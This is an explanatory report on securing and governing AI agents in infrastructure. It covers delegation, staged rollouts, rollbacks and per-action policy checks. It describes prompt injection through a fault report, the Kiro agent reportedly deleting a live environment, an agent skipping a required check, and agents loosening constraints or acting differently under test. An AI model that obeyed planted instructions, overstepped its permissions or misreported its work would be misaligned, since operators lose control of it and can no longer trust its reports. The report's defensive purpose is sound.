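An agent with its own identity can still act for a person. The token then names both, so a log entry can show, for example, that the scheduling agent made a request for the maintenance manager. Recording both names is easy, but every system that handles the request has to accept tokens with two names, and older industrial systems may accept only one username and password. An operator could place a gateway in front of such a system to hold the password without sharing it with agents and to record which agent made each request.

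### When an agent creates another agent

Some agents can start sub-agents, temporary agents that handle part of a task. The scheduling agent might create one to look up the price of a replacement bearing. Sharing the scheduling agent's own token would be easy, but the sub-agent could then also book crews and order parts, and the log would not distinguish between the two agents. It is safer for each agent to pass on only part of its authority.

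| Holder | What it may do | When the authority ends |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance manager | Book crews and order parts up to $10,000 | When the manager leaves the job |
| Scheduling agent | Book crews and order parts up to $2,000 | After 15 minutes, unless renewed |
| Price-checking sub-agent | Read bearing prices in one supplier's catalog | After 5 minutes, with no renewal |

Two rules limit authority in a delegation chain: a sub-agent gets only the rights its parent both holds and passes on, and its authority ends no later than the parent's. If every link follows these rules, authority cannot grow as the chain gets longer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prohibit unapproved delegation that lacks an expiry time and a record of each grant. If the catalog receives a strange request, the utility can use that record to trace it back to the scheduling agent and then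 to the manager.

Expiry times also limit the damage that can occur when somebody withdraws authority and not every system is notified. Suppose the utility cancels the scheduling agent's access at 10:00, just after the agent has created the sub-agent. The supplier's catalog may not be notified of the cancellation, but the sub-agent's token will stop working by 10:05.

These rules limit what a sub-agent can do, but its parent may still trust a false answer. If a fake catalog page lists a bearing at a tenth of its real price, the sub-agent can report that price without exceeding its permissions, and the scheduling agent may order from the wrong supplier. The technical standards for such chains are also unfinished. NIST points to a draft called Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of an authorization from one link to the next and narrow the authorization along the way.

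### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a trusted program that someone uses to do what they are not permitted to do themselves. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company lets an agent install security patches and gives it permission to write anywhere on the company's computers. An insider without administrator rights asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. Nobody has stolen a password, and the records show the deletion as the work of a legitimate agent.

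The obvious remedy is to check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's, and to allow only what both may do. If a contractor may not order parts, the scheduling agent should refuse the contractor's order, even though it could place the same order for the manager. The system that receives the order should enforce this, since a message might persuade the agent that the contractor has special permission.

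The remedy works less well when the instruction does not come from the requester. The maintenance manager may ask the scheduling agent to process the day's fault reports, one of which contains an instruction to order ten pumps. Both the manager and the agent are allowed to order parts, so checking their permissions would not reveal that the order came from whoever wrote the fault report. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian has a version of this problem because it reads public websites before it adjusts a mobile network.

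To catch such an order, the operator would have to track where each piece of text came from and treat instructions from outsiders as information only. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, lists this kind of tracking among its areas of interest. The tracking is difficult because a language model blends everything it reads into one answer. A spending cap is cruder, but it would block the purchase of the ten pumps wherever the instruction came from.

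### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

A disputed case at Amazon Web Services (AWS) shows how much can depend on an agent's permissions. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* summarizes a Financial Times report that a system used by AWS customers was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment." In Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, employees say that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

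Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls." It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. No customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also called the report of a second event that affected AWS "entirely false." According to Techzine, a spokesperson added that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected."

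An infrastructure operator would want to guard against both the problem the employees describe and the one Amazon describes. If the employees are right, an agent should have its own identity and a narrower role than its user's, and deleting a live system should require a second person's approval. If Amazon is right that the weak point was the permission settings, the operator should also regularly compare the access that people and tools have with the access it meant to give them.

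The accounts differ mainly over whether the agent itself added a risk. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The permissions would have let a person delete the environment too, but an engineer who wanted a modest change would probably not have started by deleting a running system. Amazon's reply does not address the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment. One incident cannot show that agents make such mistakes more often than people, and Techzine notes that there is no evidence that they do.

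Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production, meaning the live systems that customers use. This remedy fits either account. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* emphasizes that Amazon added it only after the incidents.

### The control plane is the most valuable target

An operator changes its agents' identities, configurations and permissions through a central system called the control plane. An attacker who steals one pump agent's credentials can falsify reports from one station, but one who takes over an administrator's account in the control plane can raise the vibration limit at all fifty stations, register a new agent and give it access to the pump controllers. The attacker might also replace the hashes that the utility uses to detect drift, so that every agent would seem to match its approved definition.

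An honest mistake can spread just as widely. In March 2026, Amazon reviewed a series of outages on its shopping website. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but Amazon said publicly that only one incident involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Even by Amazon's account, its systems let one engineering team's mistake have a "broader impact" than it should have had.

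Agents should have as little access to the control plane as possible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. Read literally, that rule would still let two agents widen each other's privileges. A stricter rule would prohibit agents from changing the privileges of any agent in the fleet.

#### Two-person approval

With two-person approval, no single account can change the fleet. A change to the vibration limit could go like this:

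1. An engineer proposes the new limit and gives a reason.
2. The control plane shows a second engineer the exact difference and every agent that it affects.
3. The second engineer approves that exact version. Any later edit cancels the approval.
4. The control plane releases the approved version and records both names.

The benefit depends on the second engineer checking the change. If each engineer would miss one bad change in ten and they check independently, both will miss about one in a hundred, but if the second always trusts the first, one in ten will still get through. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that several agents and a person approve those with high stakes. However, agents that run on the same model may miss the same problems, so three approvals from them could be little better than one.

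Companies do not apply such reviews to every change. Amazon said its junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (Fortune, 2026). That may be reasonable for a shopping website, where a second review of each small change would slow the work. A utility could make a similar distinction by letting one engineer correct a station's name but requiring two for any change to an alarm limit or a permission.

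#### Separation of duties

Two-person approval fails if one person can control both accounts. An administrator who can create accounts and also propose changes could create a second account and use it to approve their own work. Operators therefore have one person write a change, another approve it, and a third manage accounts, and none of them can edit the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners propose separating agents' duties as well, with roles such as "Reader" for agents that gather information and "Actuator" for those that act on it.

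Requiring a second person to approve each change is hard for small operators, and impossible without outside help for a water authority with one employee. A neighboring utility could serve as the second approver. The vendor could also do it, although it would then be checking changes to its own product. Alternatively, the authority could delay every change by a day and notify a board member, who would then have time to object.

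Emergencies need a different path. If a wrong alarm limit is hiding a failing pump at 3 a.m., the engineer on duty cannot wait for a colleague to wake up. Many organizations keep a sealed emergency account for this purpose. Using it should alert others immediately, access should end after about an hour, and someone else should review every change the next day.

#### Logs that reveal tampering

An intruder who controls the fleet will want to remove the traces. The operator can make this detectable with a chain of hashes, the short strings that change whenever the underlying text changes. The logging software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

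*hash of entry 40 = H(text of entry 40, hash of entry 39)*

If somebody alters entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the operator should regularly send the latest hash somewhere its own administrators cannot change it, such as to another organization. If the operator does this hourly, the intruder could rewrite only the entries added since the last copy without leaving evidence.

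Such a log is tamper-evident, so the operator can detect changes but not necessarily prevent them. It also does not protect against entries that were false from the start. An agent's own report that it booked one crew proves little, but the work-order system can record what the agent actually booked. This is one reason to follow the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to give agents no write access to logs. They also recommend requiring a person's approval before any logs are deleted, which would have stopped the patching agent in their example.

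### NIST's work on agent identity

Utilities could build most of this from existing standards. OAuth 2.0, which is widely used, governs how systems issue and accept access tokens. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities without a person having to hand out passwords. NIST argues that operators should build on such standards now and not wait for new ones designed for agents. In September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines, which address federal agencies and cloud providers, cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens.

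NIST's project on agent identity itself is at an earlier stage. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues consists largely of questions, including how to manage agents' keys, delegate authority and keep logs that nobody can alter. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and does not yet include a draft project description. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples from its laboratories.

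There is already some agreement about what the guide should contain. NIST separately asked for views on agent security as part of its wider standards program. The filings favored unique credentials for each agent, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Several of the companies that filed, such as Okta, sell identity products and would benefit from such rules, but the advice also matches what the five governments' cybersecurity agencies recommend.

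The guide may be less useful to infrastructure operators than to other companies. The concept paper suggests studying agents used in office work, cybersecurity and software development, none of which involves controlling physical equipment. NIST has also left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase, so a utility that exchanges messages with a manufacturer's agent would have to decide for itself how far to trust that agent.

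The standards for those exchanges are still unsettled. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals for authorizing agents, both called AAuth, one of which would extend OAuth. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a third approach. An operator that buys a proprietary identity system today could find it incompatible with its suppliers' systems in a few years.

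Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) want governments to push for common standards before that happens. They propose lasting, verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, and recommend that governments require operators to adopt them or reward those that do. They are mainly concerned about attacks by AI agents. In February 2026, for example, researchers discovered that attackers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to compromise Mexican government bodies and water utilities.

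An attacker has no reason to give its agent an honest identifier. The proposal would still help if nearly all legitimate agents carried one, because an agent without one would then stand out. Suppose a utility receives 1,000 connections a day from legitimate agents and one from an attacker's agent without an identifier. The utility would have 501 unidentified connections to examine if half the legitimate agents lacked identifiers, but only 11 if 1 percent did, few enough for one person to check in a morning.

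## Releasing changes in stages and reversing them

Two engineers can approve a change to a fleet without knowing whether it will work, so operators test it through a staged rollout. They release the change to a few agents first, which software engineers call a canary release, and to more only after it has passed checks. If the change fails, a rollback returns the agents to an earlier approved configuration.

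### From simulator to full fleet

Suppose the water utility has allowed its fifty pump agents to slow a pump down, and now wants to replace the model behind them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a staged release for controllers that learn by trial and error, and the same stages also suit agents like these. The new controller is first tested on stored cases and in simulators, then runs beside the live one without controlling anything, and only then gets a limited release.

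| Stage | What the new version may do | Example of a condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Control simulated pumps | It recognizes at least 99 of 100 recorded bearing failures |
| Shadow mode | Read live data and log what it would have done | Engineers can explain every disagreement with the current version |
| Canary | Slow down five real pumps, by 10 percent at most | Four weeks without a missed failure or an unexplained slowdown |
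| Wider release | Control 15 pumps, then 30, then all 50 | The same condition, at every step |

A good simulator for the first stage is a digital twin, a computer model of a physical system that is continually updated with measurements. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) reports tests of language-model agents on a twin of the Greek transmission grid. The 118 tasks included misleading requests, corrupted measurements and failed services. The main model completed 93.7 percent of 590 runs, so about 37 runs failed without affecting the real grid. The researchers also removed the software that blocks unapproved actions, which no grid operator could responsibly do on live equipment. The model then carried out all 45 of the actions that needed approval.

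A digital twin can still leave out physics that matters. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) mentions temperature changes and the time coolant flow takes to settle, which simpler planning models omit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may also behave differently when it is being tested. An artificial scenario may be easy to recognize as a test.

Shadow mode reduces both problems because the new version receives live data. The new version must have no write access, or it would be a second controller. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on a simulated robot arm, using upgrades with planted faults. Of the problems detected before activation, 40 percent appeared only in shadow mode, including repeated retries, which isolated tests had missed entirely.

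Shadow mode cannot show the effects of the new version's decisions. If the new version would have slowed a pump and the current version did not, the next readings come from a pump at full speed. The utility learns what the new version would have done first, but not how the pump would have responded or what the new version would have done next.

Operators can answer that question in the canary stage if they set the rules beforehand. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes several rules but does not test them on a real agent. The operator freezes the new version, sets the conditions for success, and names who has the authority to stop the trial. The agent may not change itself during the trial, because the version being observed would then differ from the one that passed the earlier tests. If a pump agent keeps notes, the operator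 must therefore limit what it may store or treat a large change in its memory as a new version.

The conditions should include a comparison with a fixed older version as well as the latest one. Suppose the utility accepts any release that misses at most one percentage point more failing bearings than its predecessor. Ten releases could each pass and together miss ten points more. Lonkar deals with this by giving every replacement of the reference version its own allowance:

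*largest permitted loss since the original = current allowance + sum of the allowances used at each change of reference*

The utility can then put a limit on the total instead of discovering it years later.

Staging can reduce the benefit of upgrades. When Qin and colleagues activated every upgrade immediately, the robot's final task success rate was 72.9 percent, but 60 percent of activations in the final round were unsafe. With staging, none were unsafe and the success rate was 67.4 percent. A robot that never received an upgrade reached 65.5 percent. The differences in success were small compared with the variation between runs, so the experiment gives better evidence that staging blocked bad upgrades than that it preserved the benefits of good ones.

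### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known recent failure to stage a change involved conventional software, not an AI agent. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sells Falcon, a program that watches customers' computers for attacks. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out a faulty Falcon configuration file that crashed computers running Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected computers at 8.5 million, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

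According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the defect was that the definition for one type of detection rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because Falcon never looked for the missing value. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its list. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

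CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule, but all 12 of its automated test cases used the wildcard in the last field instead of a specific value, and so did the first rules it released. CrowdStrike had also written its program for checking new files on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) adds that the company relied partly on its earlier releases of such rules, all of which had worked. Because none of them had used a specific value in the last field, their success was no evidence that a rule with one would work.

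CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released configuration files through a faster process so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. A cautious customer that kept an older version of the program could still receive the faulty file at the same time as everyone else.

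The company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. On average, more than 100,000 computers a minute received it and crashed. Each computer crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of communication between programs, so a trial on a few hundred computers would very probably have exposed the fault before most customers received the file.

CrowdStrike now releases these files to successively larger groups, waits after each step to collect data, and can reverse the release if problems appear. It tests every new rule, and customers can choose when and where to install the files. Falcon also checks that a value exists before reading it. In October 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and their Australian counterpart advised software makers to put both configuration changes and code through defined phases. The Australian Signals Directorate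 (2024) cited the CrowdStrike outage when it published the advice.

An agent's instructions and alarm limits could easily take the same shortcut if staff treat them less carefully than program code.

### How long a trial has to last

A canary can reveal a fault only if the fault occurs during the trial. If it appears with probability *p* in each operation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* operations is:

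*1 − (1 − p)^n*

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one operation goes well, and (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that all *n* do. If a fault appears in 1 of 1,000 operations, the utility has a 63 percent chance of seeing it in 1,000 operations and needs about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. If each pump agent assesses its pump once an hour, five agents need 25 days to make 3,000 assessments. All fifty agents would need two and a half days, but the utility would then have exposed the whole fleet to any fault.

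The formula assumes that the operations are independent. Three thousand readings from the same five healthy pumps are nearly the same test repeated, so they provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent operations would. The formula also assumes that the utility recognizes every faulty assessment. If the utility notices only half of them, it needs about 6,000 operations instead of 3,000.

Rare conditions are even harder to catch in a trial. A one-week trial has about a 2 percent chance of encountering a condition that arises once a year, and the trial would have to run for about three years to raise that chance to 95 percent. Adding agents at more stations helps if the condition arises independently at each one. If a type of sensor failure happens once a year per station, a one-week trial at fifty stations has a 62 percent chance of encountering at least one. But the stations share the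 same weather, so a trial with fifty agents is no more likely to encounter the yearly heat wave than a trial with one.

A trial in mild weather gives little evidence of how an agent will perform in summer heat, however many operations it includes. The utility has to test the agent under conditions that an ordinary trial may miss. It can replay sensor data from the last heat wave in the simulator, deliberately cut an agent's network connection, or run the new version in shadow mode through a whole summer.

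*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the data a canary depends on may shift while it runs. If the utility compares the new version's alarms in July with the old version's in June, it cannot tell whether the model or the heat caused the difference. It should run both versions at the same time, at similar stations.

### Choosing where to start

Online services often choose their canary by percentage. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), for example, describes new versions that first handle 1 to 5 percent of conversations. That works when there are millions of conversations and a bad one wastes some of a customer's time. In a fleet of fifty pump agents, 5 percent is two or three stations, and the choice of stations matters.

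Suppose five of the fifty stations have an older type of pump controller. If the utility picks five stations at random for the trial, there is a 58 percent chance that none of them has the old controller. The trial could then succeed and the release could still fail at every station that has one. If the utility deliberately includes one of these stations, it can test the update on the old controller without making the trial any larger.

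The order of release should take region into account because stations depend on each other. A random sample could include both a pump and its only backup. The utility should keep one of them on the old version until the new version has passed on the other, and should finish one pressure zone before starting the next. A failure then affects an area that neighboring zones can help supply.

An incident in the United States shows why equipment type and operating condition should be considered together. On July 10, 2024, data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched from the grid to backup power after a fault on a transmission line. NERC's *Incident Review* found that some backup systems returned to grid power within moments of a voltage dip, while others typically needed someone to switch them back by hand. Some data centers also had counters that triggered a switch to backup power after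 three dips in a minute. The line's automatic attempts to restore service caused six faults in 82 seconds, and most of the demand was lost on the third. A test with a single dip would not have triggered the counters.

Choosing stations at random within each group is still useful, because engineers may otherwise pick the ones they know run well. After the first stage has covered every type of equipment, engineers can also use a random sample of the remaining stations to estimate how often the new version fails overall.

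### A setting that was right for one unit and wrong for all

The stages described so far check individual agents for faults, so they can miss a setting that works well in every unit and becomes dangerous only when too many units share it. Germany's solar power systems, which also used conventional automation, had such a setting.

The European grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency rises when generators produce more power than consumers use. From 2005 and 2006, German rules required small generators on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Switching off reduces a surplus, so the rule made sense for each unit, and solar power was negligible at the time. But by 2012, Germany had about 31 gigawatts of it, around 70 percent on the low-voltage network, according to Döring, who worked for the energy consultancy Ecofys.

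*Grid-related ancillary services*, from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), cites a study that found about 9 gigawatts of solar capacity could switch off at once on a sunny day. Döring gives a worst case of 14 gigawatts. The European grid kept enough reserve to cover a loss of only 3 gigawatts, so a modest surplus of power could have turned into a severe shortage within moments. The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 hertz during major disturbances in 2003 and 2006, before the country had much solar power.

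A canary release would not have revealed this problem. If 1 percent of those 9 gigawatts had switched off, the grid would have lost 0.09 gigawatts, with little effect. Even with a release to 30 percent of the systems, the loss would have stayed within the reserve. The danger depended on the total, so somebody had to work out what would happen if every unit acted at once, and repeat the analysis as the number of units grew.

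Changing the setting was slow because most of the equipment had no remote connection. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from a German grid technology forum, counted about 315,000 systems to convert, most of which needed a visit. Installers could convert 8,500 to 11,000 a month, so the work would take about three years. It would cost an estimated 65 to 175 million euros. Döring later put the number of systems at about 400,000. pv Europe reports that all pre-2012 systems above ten kilowatts have since been converted. Newer inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. FNN also considered giving different types of inverter different shutdown frequencies.

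On July 22, 2026, data centers in Virginia drawing about 3,800 megawatts disconnected from the grid after a line fault, the largest such event that PJM, the regional grid operator, has recorded. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, an Amazon Web Services engineer argues that the equipment tripped together because companies had copied the same designs from site to site, and that no individual setting was wrong.

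A common-mode failure occurs when many units fail at once because they share a component, setting or weakness. A water utility with fifty pumping stations could cause one by letting every AI agent stop its pump when the motor reaches 90 degrees Celsius. This setting would protect each motor, but on a very hot afternoon thirty pumps might stop within minutes and leave part of the city without pressure. The utility could instead have the agents slow the pumps gradually, give stations different limits, or cap how many pumps may be off at once. It should test the setting on a simulation of all fifty stations, because a test at one station would not reveal the problem.

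### Widening authority as well as numbers

A staged rollout can expand by running the new version on more agents or by letting each agent do more without a person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call the second approach "graduated autonomy". They recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in steps, and reducing them after failures.

A pump agent might start by reporting problems, then propose new pump speeds, then change the speed after approval, and finally change it by up to 5 percent without approval. The utility should avoid adding stations and expanding the agent's authority in the same step, because if something goes wrong, it will not know which change to reverse.

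The canary formula also shows how much evidence each step needs. If staff have checked 300 proposals and found none harmful, the true rate of harmful proposals could still be as high as 1 percent, because an agent with that rate would produce 300 harmless proposals in a row about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, fifty agents that each act ten times a day would cause about five harmful actions a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the utility would need about 30,000 proposals without a harmful one. It can rarely collect that many for serious actions, so it also needs limits that keep the harm from any single wrong action tolerable.

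Advice provides little evidence when nobody uses it, as happened with Swissgrid's Optimizer in its early days. Shadow mode is then a better source because it records every decision the system would have made, whether or not anyone asks for its advice.

Operators can reduce an agent's authority faster than they increase it. After one serious error, an agent could immediately be restricted to proposing actions again, and regaining its authority could take weeks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In infrastructure, people or other controls must then take over the agent's work. If fifty agents that each run a pump lose their authority at once, the control room needs enough people, or simple automatic controls, to run all fifty pumps.

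### When the vendor changes the model

A vendor's change to a hosted model can reach every agent on the same day unless the operator requests one exact version (version pinning). Pinning lets the operator choose when to switch and put the new model through all the release stages. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the pinned versions of the model, instructions, tools and policies with every run.

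A new model can be better in general and still do worse at a particular utility, because engineers wrote the agents' instructions around the old model's behavior. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* describes a company that keeps test results for each model and repeats the full set of tests before moving to another. A utility could run such tests on its recorded pump failures whenever a vendor releases a model, long before the utility has to switch.

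Pinning a version only postpones the change, because vendors eventually retire old versions. Suppose a utility's release process takes 16 weeks: two in the simulator, four in shadow mode, four in the canary stage and six in the wider release. If the vendor gives 90 days' notice, the utility is about three weeks short and must skip a stage or run some stations without agents. It should therefore negotiate a notice period at least as long as its release process.

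When a vendor retires a model, the utility also loses the ability to return to it. If the new model fails a month after the vendor has switched off the old one, the utility can restore the old instructions but not the model they were written for. It needs another tested fallback, such as a second vendor's model or the fixed vibration alarms it used before it had agents. It could also run an openly available model, which no vendor can withdraw, on its own computers, but it would then have to maintain the hardware and security itself.

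### Urgent security fixes

Slow release works poorly when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. CrowdStrike sent its files quickly for this reason. An operator that put every fix through 16 weeks of trials would leave its agents exposed for most of that time.

Operators can usually shorten a staged release instead of skipping it entirely. Suppose the utility estimates a 1 percent chance per day that someone will exploit a flaw in its pump agents, and a 2 percent chance that the fix itself will disable them. A one-day trial on five agents, which would catch nine out of ten faulty fixes, would reduce the risk from the fix to 0.2 percent but add about a 1 percent risk of attack. If both outcomes would be equally bad, the trial would reduce the total risk from 2 percent to about 1.2 percent. A four-week trial would be much worse than no trial because it would add a 25 percent chance of attack.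 Real estimates will be rough, but a short trial will often be worthwhile because many serious faults appear within hours.

The utility can also gain time by reducing what an attacker could reach. It could withdraw the agents' permission to change pump speeds, or disconnect the vulnerable tool, while the fix goes through its stages. Those measures need advance testing too, because they change how the pumps run.

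A fast route for urgent fixes becomes dangerous when staff begin to use it for ordinary changes. An operator can prevent this by limiting the types of change it allows. For example, staff could use it to block a malicious web address or close a connection, but never to change an alarm limit or widen a permission.

### What a rollback restores

Restoring the old model may not be enough to roll back a release, because the instructions, memory format and tools may have changed with it. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends treating all the dependent parts as one unit. Lonkar would prepare a recovery package before the release, with the earlier configuration, the tool versions and any steps for converting stored data back. If the new pump agents store their notes in a format that the old ones cannot read, the utility needs that conversion ready before the first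 failure.

A new version can also break the procedure for reversing it. Qin and colleagues give the example of a robot upgrade that skips an optional alignment check that the rollback procedure depended on. In their simulations, rollback restored a safe working state in about 80 percent of attempts. They calculated that the success rate would fall to 58 percent if nobody checked beforehand whether each upgrade could still be reversed. These figures come from one simulated robot arm, but they are a good reason to rehearse a rollback on a canary station instead of assuming it will work.

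Even a perfect rollback restores only the configuration. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but that did not restart the computers that had already crashed. About 99 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon were online again by July 29, ten days later. *Task-State Governance* (2026) separates actions into those an operator can reverse, those it can only compensate for, and those that are irreversible. These categories apply to the water utility as follows.

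| The agent's action | What the utility can do afterwards | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Raised an alarm limit | Restore the old limit | Any failure that the agent missed in the meantime |
| Booked a crew for the wrong station | Cancel the booking or redirect the crew | Lost working hours |
| Ordered the wrong bearing | Return it | Shipping costs and a delayed repair |
| Ran a pump against a closed valve | Repair or replace the pump | The damage, and less spare capacity until then |

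Some actions can be reversed only if the agent prepares in advance. *CoAgent* (2026) proposes building each tool in three parts: one saves what is needed to undo the action, one carries out the action, and one can reverse it. A tool that changes the pumping schedule would first save the existing one. Payments and emails to outsiders cannot be undone this way, so CoAgent marks the tools that send them as unrecoverable and delays their actions until no earlier work could still force a reversal. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27.

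False data can survive a rollback as well. If a faulty version recorded worn bearings as healthy, the restored version may read those records and leave the pumps running. The scheduling agent may already have canceled repairs because of them. The utility has to trace what the faulty version wrote and where that data was used, which is much easier if every record includes the version number of the agent that made it.

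Repeating an action can be as harmful as failing to undo it. *UndoBench* (2026) includes cases in which an outside system completes an action but the confirmation never arrives. If the scheduling agent restarts without a record that its order for a pump went through, it may order a second one. Before it tries again, it should check the supplier's system for the first order. *UndoBench* also covers faults during the reversal, such as a cancellation that stops halfway.

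When a utility reverses a release, it should check the equipment before it gives the restored agents any authority. It can stop the rollout, hold the pumps in a safe state, load the earlier configuration and compare it with the approved record. Staff then need to find out which valves are open, which pumps are running and which orders are still pending, because the old version has no record of what the new one did.

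The utility should also return the stations to normal a few at a time. NERC warns that large loads can cause new problems for the grid if they all reconnect without control. Similarly, fifty agents that restart their pumps in the same minute could overload the local power supply or send a pressure surge through the pipes.

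## Checking each action while agents run

An agent version that passed every stage of its release can still take a harmful action. Operators can stop some of these actions with a policy engine, a component outside the agents that checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. When a pump agent requests to slow its pump by 10 percent, the engine compares the request with the operator's rules and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Because the rules are stored outside the agent, text that misleads the agent does not change them.

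### Why permission for each action is not enough

Ordinary permissions depend on who the agent is and what kind of action it requests. A water utility's pump agent might be allowed to close an outlet valve and to start a pump. Both actions are routine, but starting the pump after closing the valve can wreck the pump. A permission system that ignores earlier actions must either allow both actions or forbid one altogether.

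Repetition and timing cause similar problems. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that uses one approval twice and two agents that both hold a lock meant for one. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a series of switching steps in a power grid can pass through an unsafe state before ending in a safe one.

An agent can also break a rule by skipping a step. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processed dashcam video for a self-driving car. One tool estimated the camera's motion, and another used that estimate to pick out moving objects. The rules required the agent to check the estimate before the second tool used it, but the agent skipped the check. Every tool call was valid on its own, and the final file passed its format check.

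An agent that cannot solve a problem may loosen the problem's constraints. Suppose a pressure-planning agent looks for a pumping schedule that keeps every zone above 3 bar, finds none, and lowers the limit to 2.5 bar to get an answer. If the policy engine checks the schedule against the limit in the agent's plan, every action will pass. Zhang and colleagues predict this failure for grid agents but have not tested the prediction. The engine needs its own copy of the limit that the agent cannot change.

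### "Policies on Paths"

Kaptein and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical framework in March 2026, under the subtitle "Policies on Paths". The path is the list of steps an agent has taken so far in a task. Each policy is a function with four inputs:

- the agent's identity, including its owner, purpose and risk class
- the path so far
- the proposed action and its details
- shared state, meaning facts that the engine records about all the agents

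Each check outputs the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same probability, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision. Ordinary permissions are policies that ignore the path and the shared state. Written instructions to the agent do not count as policies here, because they make a violation less likely but cannot stop one.

The engine combines the scores of all its policies into one step score:

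*step score = 1 − (1 − score of policy 1) × (1 − score of policy 2) × …*

Suppose the pump agent at station 12 proposes to slow its pump because of high vibration. One policy protects the pressure in the zone. The shared state shows that the pump at station 14, which supplies the same zone, is out for repair, so the chance of violating this policy is scored at 0.1. Another policy allows slowdowns only for real faults. The path shows that the agent has not tested its vibration sensor since a restart, so the chance of violating this policy is scored at 0.2. The chance of violating neither is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the step score is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

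The operator decides what happens at each score level. It might allow actions that score up to 0.15, block those above 0.5, and have the engine "steer" the agent in between, for instance by requesting a sensor test. If the test goes well, the second policy's score might fall to 0.01. The step score would then be about 0.11, and the slowdown could go ahead.

The pressure policy works only if the shared state is current. If the agents at stations 12 and 14 ask to stop their pumps at the same moment, the engine might approve both requests because its records still show both pumps running. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends one common lock for everything that can change an instrument, including staff screens and scripts. A utility could have one lock per pressure zone that also covers manual changes.

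Some policies need checking only once per task. For example, the engine can compare an agent's definition hash with the register when the task starts. For most other policies, it can keep a short summary, such as whether someone has approved the task, instead of rereading the whole path at every step.

### Problems with the risk budget

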